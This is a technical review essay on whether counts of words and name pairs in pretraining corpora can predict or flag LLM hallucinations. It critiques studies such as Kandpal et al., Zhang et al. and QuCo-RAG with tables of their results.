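1. Half the test items are true and half are false, so twice the error rate on the test equals the share of falsehoods accepted plus the share of truths rejected.
2. Every accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/|E|. If the classifier accepts a share x of all the falsehoods, the model therefore generates those falsehoods at a rate of at least x.
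3. Suppose the classifier rejects a share y of the truths. Calibration means that the model generates statements below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training text, with a difference of at most δ. So it generates them at a rate of at least y − δ. True statements can account for only |V|/|E| of this, since there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are falsehoods.
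4. Adding the two rates gives the bound.

If a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, no classifier can tell the right date from the others. Whether it accepts every date or rejects every date, it gets half the test items about that person wrong. If this happens for 20% of people, the error rate on the test is 10%, and doubling it gives 20% again.

Standard pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling that probability up or down would improve its predictions, and training pushes the model toward such improvements. Later training stages can break calibration, so Kalai and colleagues claim that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*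 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), again traces hallucination to statistical pressure from next-word pretraining.

The general argument also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, and a corpus count would be of little use there.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link by controlling how often each fact occurred. They trained simple models on 10,000 statements about films to predict each word from the one before it. As the share of facts seen once went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The smaller rise in hallucinations doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound subtracts calibration error, and calibration got worse as the share rose.

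In small transformer models that Miao and Kearns fine-tuned on invented biographies, hallucinations were again less common when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. But the hallucination rate also depended on how they trained the models. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40% in one model, while late repetition increased them in two others.

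### What the bound implies for a lookup

These papers are about why models err, so using them to justify a corpus lookup is an inference. In the idealised corpus, where no falsehood has any support, a lookup that recognised a claim in any wording would flag every false answer. It would also flag correct answers that are missing from the corpus. In the birthday example, these are lucky guesses, about one in 365, so 99.7% of the flagged answers would be false.

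This precision depends on assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption fails in science, where the data make some unseen statements much more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Having more facts that appeared only once in the training data led to more correct discoveries.

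In this theory, if a share γ of the model's plausible unseen statements is true, the model makes γ/(1 − γ) true ones, or discoveries, for each false one. A lookup that flags all these statements would have a precision of 1 − γ, so if γ were one half, half of the flags would fall on correct answers. γ can also be high for ordinary questions, if they have few possible answers or contain a hint.

A second difficulty is that the corpus may state a rare true fact only once, so the lookup has to distinguish one mention from none. If a search misses a fifth of the documents that state a claim, each independently of the others, because of an unlisted alias or a different spelling, it will return zero for 20% of the true claims that the corpus states once, 4% of those it states twice and 0.03% of those it states five times. Missed documents therefore matter most for rarely stated facts, and models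 make most of their errors on those facts.

### Accuracy rises with the count of the correct answer

The best-known measurements of this pattern date from 2022 and concern models much weaker than today's. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran an entity linker, a program that recognises names in text and matches them to encyclopedia entries, over 2.1 terabytes of training data. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mentioned both the question's main subject and the correct answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace.

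On the TriviaQA question set, the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when its pretraining data contained around ten relevant documents, and over 55% when it contained around 10,000. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rarest questions, so those questions weren't just harder. Even with 10,000 relevant documents, the model could get more than four questions in ten wrong, so a high count doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

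To test whether the documents caused the accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice on C4. For the second run, they chose 100 questions from each range of counts and removed every document that contained the subject and the correct answer, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many documents in the full corpus. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general and may explain part of the drop. Both models did badly on questions with few documents, and the difference between them was small. The experiment therefore supports a causal effect at high counts but gives little information about the difference between one document and none.

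One result supports counting pairs of names instead of single names. Across all questions, accuracy also rose with the count of the subject alone and with the count of the answer alone, but both relationships disappeared among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. For these rare pairs, which matter most to a lookup, how often either name appears seems to be a poor substitute for how often the two appear together.

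Co-occurrence is still a rough measure of how well the corpus supports an answer. Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some relevant information, and 40% contained none.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, instead measured how popular each question's subject was, using monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Their question set, PopQA, has 14,000 questions of 16 types. GPT-3 answered 35% of them correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 with the least popular subjects. A smaller GPT-Neo model, with 6 billion parameters, answered 15% of those 4,000 correctly, so extra size helped little. However, Kandpal and colleagues found steady gains from size on rare facts, but estimated that matching human accuracy would take a model with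 over a quintillion parameters, which extrapolates far beyond the models they tested.

Mallen and colleagues found almost no link between popularity and accuracy on questions about countries, which the models answered accurately at all levels of popularity. The models could often guess a person's country from their name. On questions about colour, they tended to give the most common answer, such as red. On questions like these, γ may be high, so flags on unsupported answers would often be false alarms.

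This study shows a practical use for popularity, though it has no causal test. Its system looked up a Wikipedia passage only when the subject's popularity was below a threshold. This raised accuracy by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

### Newer tests on open models

Later work on models with public training data has found the same relationship. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) follows an OLMo model through six stages of pretraining in several languages. How often a fact appeared in the corpus strongly predicted whether the model recalled it, and this link emerged early and strengthened during training.

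In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models, ranging from 0.4 to 32 billion parameters, about each subject under several names. One 12-billion-parameter model correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Accuracy rose with both the frequency of the name used in the question and the combined frequency of all the subject's names.

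These two frequencies tend to rise together, so the researchers also measured each one's correlation with accuracy while holding the other constant. For questions that used the title of the subject's Wikipedia article, the combined frequency still had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.20, while the correlation for the particular name's frequency fell to about zero. A lookup that searches for only one form of a name therefore uses the less informative count. The correlations are also modest, so frequency leaves much of the variation in accuracy between questions unexplained.

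Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, extend the pattern to scholarly references, where Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical need for errors. They evaluated 38 models on more than 8,900 references. For 16 of the models, model size and how often the topic appeared in the training data together explained 60% of the variation in recall. This fits the idea that models lose facts from their training data because their capacity is limited.

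The way a corpus repeats a fact also seems to matter. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises an experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts during pretraining. Each exposure raised the probability of the fact a little, and the gain faded unless the fact came up again. The paper also describes evidence that models recall a fact much better after seeing it in varied wording than after seeing one sentence many times. Fifty copies of one press release may therefore teach a model less than five independent articles would, even though the copies add more to a simple count.

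### A detector counts a different answer

Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that contain the correct answer. A detector has no access to the correct answer, so it can count only documents that contain the model's answer. The two counts are the same when the model is right but can be very different when it is wrong. Suppose a model has to name the composer of the invented opera *The Glass Ferry*. Six pages mention the opera with its composer, Marrant, and five mention it with its librettist, Petrak.

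| Model's answer | Pages with the opera and the correct answer | Pages with the opera and the given answer | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marrant (right) | 6 | 6 | Passes |
| Petrak (wrong) | 6 | 5 | Passes |
| Wendelin (wrong) | 6 | 0 | Flags |

The long-tail studies use the first count, which is six no matter what the model answers. It helps predict how often a model will get such questions right, but it can't separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The popularity of the subject has the same limitation. BLOOM got about 75% of questions wrong when there were around ten relevant documents. A lookup would catch the wrong answers that were names that never appear with the subject and miss those that do, but the published accuracy curve doesn't show how many there were of each kind.

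Many questions contain several names, and Kandpal and colleagues counted the one that appeared most often with the correct answer. A detector also can't choose the name this way, because it doesn't have the correct answer.

They also dropped every question with a count of zero, because they thought a zero probably meant the entity linker had made a mistake. Nishida and colleagues did the same, and their requirement that the corpus count include both the subject and the particular form of its name left them with about one in seven of their test items. These researchers considered zero counts too unreliable to analyse, though zero is the signal that matters for a lookup.

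TriviaQA mostly asks about facts for which Kandpal and colleagues found between 100 and 100,000 documents. Few of the correct answers should therefore be missing from a large corpus, and most false alarms on these questions would come from flaws in the search, which better matching can reduce. The detection rate depends on how often the wrong answers appear in the corpus, which the long-tail studies did not record.

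## Do phrase counts alone separate right answers from wrong ones?

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether the words of a question and of the model's own answer are more common in the training data when the answer is right. They counted only those words, whereas the long-tail studies counted documents with the correct answer.

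The study used RedPajama-INCITE, a pair of open models from 2023 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It built a suffix array over 1.3 trillion tokens of the models' pretraining corpus. The study's code, which the GitHub account WWWonderer published as *Occurrences Score in Training Data (OSTD)*, runs the Instruct versions, which were trained further after pretraining.

The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and CoQA. The first two require the model to answer from memory. CoQA supplies a passage and asks about it, so a good answer is usually a few words copied from the passage. The main criterion, exact match, counted an answer as wrong if it differed from every reference answer. Zhang and colleagues also tried a looser criterion, which counted an answer as wrong if it scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap.

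### Two scores built from counts

The first score is the average raw count:

S_raw(z) = (1 / |G(z)|) × Σ Count(g), summed over every g in G(z)

Here z is the question or the answer, G(z) is its set of n-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens), and Count(g) is the number of times g occurs in the corpus. The study's example question begins "Published on Feb 21, 1848" and asks which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto. These are five of its 3-grams, with counts summed over all parts of the corpus.

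| 3-gram | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Published on Feb | 12,812 |
| on Feb 21 | 28,923 |
| 21, 1848 | 4,649 |
| for the Communist | 56,306 |
| Manifesto | 1,616,091 |

"Manifesto" is a 3-gram because the tokenizer splits it into "Man", "if" and "esto". The average of the five counts is about 344,000, and 94% of that comes from "Manifesto". The date identifies the book far more precisely but adds almost nothing to the average.

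The second score is the n-gram log-likelihood. It measures how often the corpus continues the first n − 1 tokens of each n-gram with its last token:

S_ng(z) = average over all n-grams of log[(Count(n-gram) + ε) / (Count(its first n − 1 tokens) + ε)]

For "on Feb 21", the program divides the phrase's count, 28,923, by the count of "on Feb". If "on Feb" occurred a million times, the ratio would be about 0.029 and its natural logarithm about −3.5. The logarithm would reach its maximum of 0 if "21" followed every "on Feb".

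The constant ε, set at 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero but gives rare text odd scores. If "on Feb" occurred a million times and "on Feb 21" never did, the logarithm would be about −32, as much as nine ordinary n-grams together. If neither occurred, the ratio would be ε/ε = 1 and the logarithm 0, the best possible value, so a sequence counts as perfectly familiar when even its opening tokens are missing from the corpus. Zhang and colleagues found that 5-grams usually did worse than 3-grams or 4-grams, and attributed this to the many 5-grams that the corpus lacks.

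The researchers computed these scores for n-grams of one to five tokens in the question and one or two tokens in the answer. They also counted the whole answer as a single string, along with key phrases that GPT-4o drew from the question, such as "authors of Communist Manifesto".

None of these counts links the question to the answer. If one model answers "Marx and Engels" and another answers "Lenin and Trotsky", the question gets the same score both times, and the answer's score depends only on how common the names are across the whole corpus. The study therefore tests whether the text is familiar, but not whether the corpus connects the answer to the question.

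### Token probability beats every count

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. On all three question sets, this average had a higher AUROC than any count.

On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the question's phrase counts predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of about 0.6, so questions in common wording were slightly more likely to get a right answer. A yes/no check that flags 30% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones would have the same AUROC. On CoQA, the question's counts had no measurable relation to correctness. On TriviaQA, the 3-gram log-likelihoods of questions answered correctly and incorrectly overlapped heavily. The difference in their averages was statistically significant (p = 0.000027), but with so many questions even a small difference would be.

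More frequent answers were typically more often right, but only up to a certain frequency. Below that point, answers tended to be genuine names. Very frequent answers were often wrong, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to memorised or templated text. No single cut-off can exploit this pattern, which runs against the idea that a high count is reassuring.

CoQA was the exception, with answers more likely to be right under exact match when the copied words occurred more often in the corpus. Length may explain some of this, because short strings occur more often and are also more likely to match a reference answer word for word. The relation was noticeably weaker under ROUGE-L, which gives credit for partial matches.

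### Adding counts to token probability

A weak signal can still help if it catches errors that a stronger one misses. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small classifiers to label answers as right or wrong, using either log-probability alone or log-probability and counts together. The classifiers were decision trees, which apply a series of yes/no cut-offs, and neural networks. The simplest baseline was a single cut-off on log-probability. Every data set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 0.5. The table gives test accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model under exact match, with the standard deviation over five runs.

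| Question set | Classifier | Log-probability only | With average raw counts | With n-gram log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Single cut-off | 0.762 ± 0.018 | | |
| TriviaQA | Tree, depth 7 | 0.758 ± 0.017 | 0.778 ± 0.014 | 0.759 ± 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | Neural network | 0.776 ± 0.023 | 0.781 ± 0.018 | 0.771 ± 0.016 |
| NQ-Open | Single cut-off | 0.642 ± 0.126 | | |
| NQ-Open | Tree, depth 7 | 0.552 ± 0.089 | 0.733 ± 0.066 | 0.612 ± 0.112 |
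| NQ-Open | Neural network | 0.546 ± 0.111 | 0.588 ± 0.102 | 0.582 ± 0.136 |
| CoQA | Single cut-off | 0.697 ± 0.012 | | |
| CoQA | Tree, depth 7 | 0.701 ± 0.020 | 0.705 ± 0.015 | 0.708 ± 0.017 |
| CoQA | Neural network | 0.707 ± 0.013 | 0.704 ± 0.020 | 0.714 ± 0.012 |

On TriviaQA, raw counts raised the accuracy of the depth-7 tree by two points, but the neural network did almost as well without them. The best accuracy of any classifier was 0.776 without counts and 0.782 with them. On CoQA, counts raised the best accuracy, which came from shallower trees, from 0.712 to 0.728.

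Even these small gains may not all come from the counts. The classifiers with counts also received the log-probability of the question, which the baselines lacked. Zhang and colleagues also picked the count features with the best AUROC, apparently on the same question sets, which would favour the classifiers that used them.

### Where the NQ-Open gain comes from

The largest gain is on NQ-Open, where raw counts raised the depth-7 tree's score from 0.552 to 0.733. But 0.552 is close to guessing, and a single cut-off on log-probability scored 0.642, so the gain over that simplest baseline is 9 points instead of 18. The n-gram log-likelihood did not beat that baseline on NQ-Open at any tree depth.

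The test sets also seem to have been very small. The NQ-Open accuracies under exact match are multiples of 1/165 to within rounding, which is what five test sets of 33 questions would give. If so, the 18-point gain is six questions per test set, and chance would typically move the accuracy on 33 questions by about 8 points. The depth-7 tree that used only log-probability scored 0.806 on its training questions, so it had mostly fitted noise.

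Zhang and colleagues checked how stable the trees were by training 200 of them on resampled data. When the trees used log-probability alone, no test question got the same label from all 200. When they also used counts, 6% did, which would be two questions out of 33.

One branch of a decision tree isolated 57 wrong outputs by the log-likelihood of their 2-grams. In all three published examples, the model had written only "Q:". The prompts contained several solved questions in a "Q:" and "A:" layout, so the model had apparently started a new question instead of answering. Identical outputs have identical counts, so a tree can isolate them easily. Their 2-gram log-likelihood of −1.42 means that a colon follows about 24% of the occurrences of "Q" in the corpus. The model's log-probability varied from −0.38 to −1.29 across the three examples, so it did not separate them as cleanly.

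An answer of "Q:" is a formatting fault because it contains no factual claim. A rule that rejects this answer would catch the fault without a trillion-token index. The study doesn't report how many of the 57 outputs were formatting faults, so some may have been factual errors.

The looser ROUGE-L criterion gives steadier results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Raw counts raised the depth-7 tree's accuracy on NQ-Open from 0.509 to 0.636, with standard deviations of about 0.03. But with the 3-billion-parameter model, they lowered accuracy on NQ-Open at every tree depth. Whether the counts help may depend on the model.

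### Ordinary phrases are often missing from the corpus

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many n-grams from the questions never occur in the 1.3 trillion tokens.

| Length | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 3 tokens | 3.3% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 4 tokens | 15.0% | 21.1% | 9.4% |
| 5 tokens | 32.0% | 44.4% | 24.8% |

The missing phrases are ordinary ones, such as "asked king to send him". The corpus also lacked 55.5% of the key phrases that GPT-4o drew from NQ-Open questions, including "completion of tower of london" and "ubuntu project founder". The corpus presumably has plenty of text about the Tower of London, but none of it uses those words in that order. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models often have to combine what they have learned, because they constantly encounter sequences they have never processed.

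A zero count for a phrase of four or five tokens is therefore weak evidence of an error. A question of ten tokens contains six 5-grams. If each were missing independently with a probability of 44.4%, about 97% of such questions would have at least one missing 5-gram. The real share must be lower, because overlapping n-grams tend to be missing together, but a rule that flagged every missing 5-gram would still flag a large share of ordinary questions. Very short phrases have the opposite problem, since almost all of them occur somewhere in the data.

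A zero count for a pair of names depends much less on wording than one for an exact phrase, because the names can appear in any order with any text between them. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) presents a system that searches the pretraining corpus for such pairs. It treats a zero count as a strong warning that an answer may be wrong, but doesn't take a positive count as a guarantee that the answer is right.

### Counting pairs of names

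A later study, *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), gives some support for counting pairs. The researchers had a small model extract a subject and an object from each sentence of an answer, then used infini-gram to count how often the main words of both occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in Wikipedia. They also checked by hand whether 700 sentences from answers by Llama 3.1 8B were correct. Of the sentences with a count of zero, 24% were correct. The share rose steadily through the five ranges of counts, to 81% for counts of 20 or more.

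In this sample, a rule that flags zero counts has a precision of 76%. We can't tell from the sample what share of wrong sentences the rule would catch, because the researchers drew a chosen number of sentences from each range instead of sampling answers at random. If 10% of all the model's sentences had a count of zero and 30% were wrong, the rule would catch 7.6 of every 30 wrong sentences, or about a quarter. Many errors also join names that often appear together, since 19% of the sentences in the highest range were wrong.

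Fan and colleagues then used the counts in training, with a small penalty for sentences with low counts and a small reward for those with high counts. The trained model answers without access to the corpus. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on TriviaQA was 57.8% before this training, 59.6% after training that rewarded only correct, well-formatted final answers, and 66.2% with the counts added. The counts therefore seem to provide information beyond whether the final answer is correct, though each result comes from a single training run.

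### Tests on confident errors

None of these studies separates confident errors from other errors, though confident errors may be common. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025), which calls them delusions, reports that they accounted for 20.8% to 77.8% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong TriviaQA answers, depending on how the researchers measured belief. For the 72-billion-parameter version, the range was 23.4% to 79.1%.

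A test restricted to confident errors would need accurate labels, because a confident right answer marked wrong would be counted as a confident error. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that exact match rejected "Hazell" where the reference answer was "James Hazell". Correcting such cases raised measured accuracy by four points for a DeepSeek model and three for Anthropic's Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues' exact-match labels probably include some such errors too.

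No published study seems to have measured how many high-confidence errors corpus counts would catch. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers offer an indirect hint. A decision tree can select answers with high log-probability and then split them by count, so adding phrase counts would have improved its accuracy if they separated right from wrong among confident answers. On TriviaQA, accuracy barely improved. The study had no joint counts, so this hint applies only to counts of separate phrases.

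Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of joint counts in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They ran GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models ten times on each SimpleQA question and took the most common answer. To measure how strongly Wikipedia links the names in the question to those in the answer, they divided the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either. They sorted the answers into five groups by this ratio.

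Wang and colleagues report that as the link grew stronger, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often, even when that answer was wrong. For the two smaller models, they also tested detectors based on token probability, entropy, attention and hidden states. All of them got worse as the link grew stronger, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the strongest links. If this pattern is general, a co-occurrence check has a serious weakness, because the errors that the model's own scores miss often involve names that do appear together. However, Wang and colleagues didn't use the link as a detector or report what share of the confident errors involved names with no shared article.

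Their controlled experiment involves a different kind of confident error, which a lookup might catch. They invented 20,000 people and trained small models on text describing half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as their birth city, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. As ρ rose to 0.9, the detectors' AUROC fell sharply, because the models confidently applied the surname pattern to people they had never read about. A search for such a person's full name would find nothing, so the answer would be flagged. But when ρ is 0.9, about nine in ten of these guesses are right, so most flags would be false alarms.

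## Does triggering retrieval on missing co-occurrence work better than triggering it on model uncertainty?

A system can respond to a warning by looking for a source and having the model rewrite the sentence. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection such as Wikipedia and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. In dynamic retrieval, the system decides, as the model writes, when to search. The timing matters because retrieved passages can also do harm. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that they can supply knowledge the model lacks, but that irrelevant or conflicting passages add uncertainty.

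Four earlier systems take the signal to search, called the trigger, from the model itself:

- FLARE searches when any token in the sentence that the model has just drafted has a probability below a threshold.
- DRAGIN combines the entropy of each token with attention, the network's weighting of the other words in the text.
- ETC tracks how entropy changes from one token to the next, and how fast that change itself is changing.
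- SeaKR estimates uncertainty from the network's hidden states.

*QuCo-RAG*, which Min, Zhang and colleagues published at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, uses counts from the pretraining corpus instead.

### The two checks in QuCo-RAG

The frequency check runs before the model writes anything. A small program lists the names in the question, and infini-gram counts how often each one occurs in the corpus. The system searches if the average count is below 1,000:

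(1/m) × Σ freq(e) < 1,000

Here m is the number of names and freq(e) is the count of the name e. The question itself serves as the search query, and the top three Wikipedia passages go into the prompt.

The co-occurrence check runs after each sentence. An extractor, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, turns the sentence into triplets of a head, a relation and a tail, such as ("Beowulf & Grendel", "directed by", "Sturla Gunnarsson"). The system then counts the windows of 1,000 tokens that contain both the head h and the tail t. It searches if any pair in the sentence has a count of zero:

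min cooc(h, t) < 1, over all triplets in the sentence

The retrieval query consists of the head and the relation, here "Beowulf & Grendel directed by". It leaves out the tail, which may be wrong. The model then rewrites the sentence with the retrieved passages in its prompt. The co-occurrence count ignores the relation because writers express relations in many ways ("employed by", "worked at"), while names vary less.

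The prompt makes extraction easier by telling the model to state one fact per sentence and to use names instead of pronouns. The researchers trained the extractor on 40,000 examples from GPT-4o-mini and tested it on 1,000 others. On sentences with facts, it matched the reference names with an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 89.9%. It correctly returned nothing for 81.8% of the sentences without facts, and for the rest it mistakenly gave the system something to check. Using GPT-4o-mini as the extractor gave slightly worse final answers, so extraction doesn't seem to be the weak point.

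### One question, step by step

One test question asks for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The director is Xawery Żuławski, and his mother is Małgorzata Braunek. Without retrieval, the model named Igor Maslennikov as the director and Natalia Maslennikova as his mother. QuCo-RAG reached the right answer in three steps.

1. "Polish-Russian War" is rare in the corpus, so the frequency check triggered a search with the whole question. With the passages in its prompt, the model named Żuławski as the director.
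2. The model then wrote that his mother was Anna Żuławski. The two names never occur together in the corpus, so the co-occurrence check flagged the sentence.
3. The system searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother", and the model rewrote the sentence with the correct name.

DRAGIN assigned low uncertainty to the wrong director, Igor Maslennikov, so it did not trigger a search at that sentence. It triggered one a sentence later, at the token "Natalia", with the query "Igor Maslennikov mother". The query contained the error, so the search could not correct it, and the final answer was Natalia Maslennikova. FLARE searched for "Igor Maslennikov" and ended with no answer.

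In this example, DRAGIN missed a confident error about the film's director, but the co-occurrence check didn't catch that error either. QuCo-RAG never made the error because its model already had passages about the film. A plain system that searched once with the original question also got the right director. DRAGIN and QuCo-RAG both triggered a search at the mother's name, with queries that joined a person's name with the word "mother". Their outcomes differed because only QuCo-RAG had the right person.

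Another example in *QuCo-RAG* tests the co-occurrence check more directly. DRAGIN gave low uncertainty to Mario Camerini, the wrong director for a film, and high uncertainty to "Il", a token from the question. The co-occurrence check flagged the answer because the film and Camerini had a co-occurrence count of zero.

### Results on the OLMo 2 models

Min and colleagues tested the system on OLMo 2 models with 1,000 questions each from 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA. Both sets require the model to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table gives exact match (EM) as a percentage.

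| Method | 7B, 2Wiki | 7B, Hotpot | 13B, 2Wiki | 13B, Hotpot | 32B, 2Wiki | 32B, Hotpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 20.1 | 22.6 | 28.5 | 24.4 | 33.3 | 22.0 |
| One search, before writing | 23.7 | 29.7 | 28.9 | 29.7 | 37.4 | 29.5 |
| Search after every sentence | 21.1 | 14.5 | 28.8 | 14.6 | 34.6 | 13.9 |
| FLARE | 22.9 | 20.3 | 26.2 | 15.3 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DRAGIN | 22.8 | 17.5 | 28.5 | 19.5 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
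| ETC | 23.4 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 29.3 | 36.0 | 30.8 |
| SeaKR | 25.3 | 24.8 | 29.6 | 26.2 | 30.2 | 28.7 |
| QuCo-RAG | 32.7 | 35.3 | 41.7 | 35.0 | 46.8 | 41.6 |

QuCo-RAG beats the best baseline by 5 to 12 points in all six columns. The standard error of a score on 1,000 questions is about 1.5 points, so chance can't explain these gaps. The paper also reports gains with Qwen, Llama and GPT models.

The uncertainty-based systems were weak baselines, however. On HotpotQA, FLARE and DRAGIN did worse than a single search at every model size, and DRAGIN did worse than no retrieval. Min and colleagues attribute this to unreliable internal signals. But searching after every sentence also hurt performance badly on HotpotQA, and that method uses no internal signal. Some of the problem may therefore come from the systems' queries or from how the model handles the retrieved passages.

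### More searches or better searches?

With the 7B model on 2WikiMultihopQA, QuCo-RAG searched 2.61 times per question, compared with 1.03 for FLARE, 1.25 for ETC, 1.27 for DRAGIN and 1.39 for SeaKR. The extra searches gave QuCo-RAG more chances to find the right page, but they can't account for its lead. The method that searched after every sentence did so 4.96 times per question and scored only 21.1. In three other settings, another method searched almost exactly as often as QuCo-RAG and still did much worse.

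| Setting | System | Searches per question | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, HotpotQA | FLARE | 1.69 | 15.3 |
| | QuCo-RAG | 1.70 | 35.0 |
| 32B, 2WikiMultihopQA | SeaKR | 2.46 | 30.2 |
| | QuCo-RAG | 2.49 | 46.8 |
| 32B, HotpotQA | SeaKR | 1.97 | 28.7 |
| | QuCo-RAG | 1.99 | 41.6 |

The systems in each pair also word their queries differently. FLARE builds its query from the doubtful draft, and the method that searches after every sentence uses the last sentence unchanged, so both may search for the error they need to correct. QuCo-RAG's query leaves out the suspect name. Isolating the trigger's effect would require giving every system the same query wording and rewriting step, which the paper doesn't do.

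The search engine also affects the scores. QuCo-RAG scored 32.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA with BM25, a word-matching formula that suits short queries made of a name and a relation. With the same triggers, the worse of two neural search models tested in place of BM25 gave 27.5. That is still above the best baseline's 25.3, but about 5 points can depend on the choice of search engine, which has nothing to do with detecting errors.

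### Removing one check at a time

The researchers also switched off each check in turn, using the 7B model and 2WikiMultihopQA.

| System | EM | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 32.7 | 2.61 |
| Co-occurrence check only | 30.2 | 1.82 |
| Frequency check only | 27.6 | 0.76 |
| One search for every question | 23.7 | 1.00 |
| No retrieval | 20.1 | 0.00 |

The co-occurrence check contributes more than the frequency check. Removing it lowers the score by 5.1 points, while removing the frequency check lowers it by 2.5. But the frequency check alone, which doesn't use the model's answer, scored 7.5 points above no retrieval. The system can therefore get about 60% of its 12.6-point gain without detecting any errors in the answer.

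With only the frequency check, the system searches once with the original question, as the single-search baseline does, but skips questions about common names. It still scored 3.9 points higher than that baseline. Min and colleagues' breakdown of the same questions by name frequency casts doubt on their suggestion that selective retrieval can beat constant retrieval.

| Average frequency of names in the question | Questions | No retrieval | One search | FLARE | DRAGIN | QuCo-RAG |
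|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 12.8 | 13.9 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 22.8 |
| 1–10 | 117 | 11.1 | 20.5 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 28.2 |
| 11–50 | 119 | 13.4 | 25.2 | 17.6 | 15.1 | 26.9 |
| 51–100 | 66 | 27.3 | 18.2 | 25.8 | 36.4 | 34.8 |
| 101–500 | 198 | 23.2 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 23.7 | 32.8 |
| 501–1,000 | 71 | 29.6 | 40.8 | 33.8 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| 1,000–5,000 | 141 | 24.1 | 29.1 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 41.8 |
| Over 5,000 | 108 | 25.9 | 29.6 | 27.8 | 29.6 | 42.6 |

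The frequency check triggers a search on the 751 questions in the first six rows and skips it on the 249 in the last two. The single-search baseline got 162 of the 751 right, and the model without retrieval got 62 of the 249 right. A system that only chose between these two methods would therefore get 224 right, a score of 22.4, but the reported score is 27.6. Skipping the search should have lowered the score slightly, because the single-search baseline got 73 of the 249 right, 11 more than the model without retrieval.

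Something other than the timing of searches therefore seems to add about 5 points. The source may be the program that builds the prompt and continues the answer, since the researchers ran each baseline from its released code. If the full system benefits in the same way, much of its 7.4-point lead over SeaKR comes from this difference rather than from better triggers.

### Rare names and common names

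QuCo-RAG had the best score in six of the eight frequency groups. For questions with an average frequency of 10 or less, FLARE and DRAGIN did about as well as no retrieval. Min and colleagues take this to mean that the model lacks a usable uncertainty signal for rare names. That may be right for frequencies of 1 to 10, where a single search almost doubled the score. But at a frequency of zero, a single search added only about one point, so triggering the same query at a better time would probably have helped little.

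Some zero counts may also come from how a title is written. An example question in the paper's prompt asks about "film Hypocrite (Film)", a form few pages would use. If the extractor keeps the "(Film)", the film counts as unknown even if the corpus mentions it often.

For names with a frequency over 1,000, competing methods' scores fell while QuCo-RAG's rose. The researchers attribute the fall to the model's overconfidence. But the score for a single search, which runs regardless of the model's confidence, fell even more, from 40.8 to about 29, so these questions may be harder. The groups are also small, with standard errors of about 4 to 6 points.

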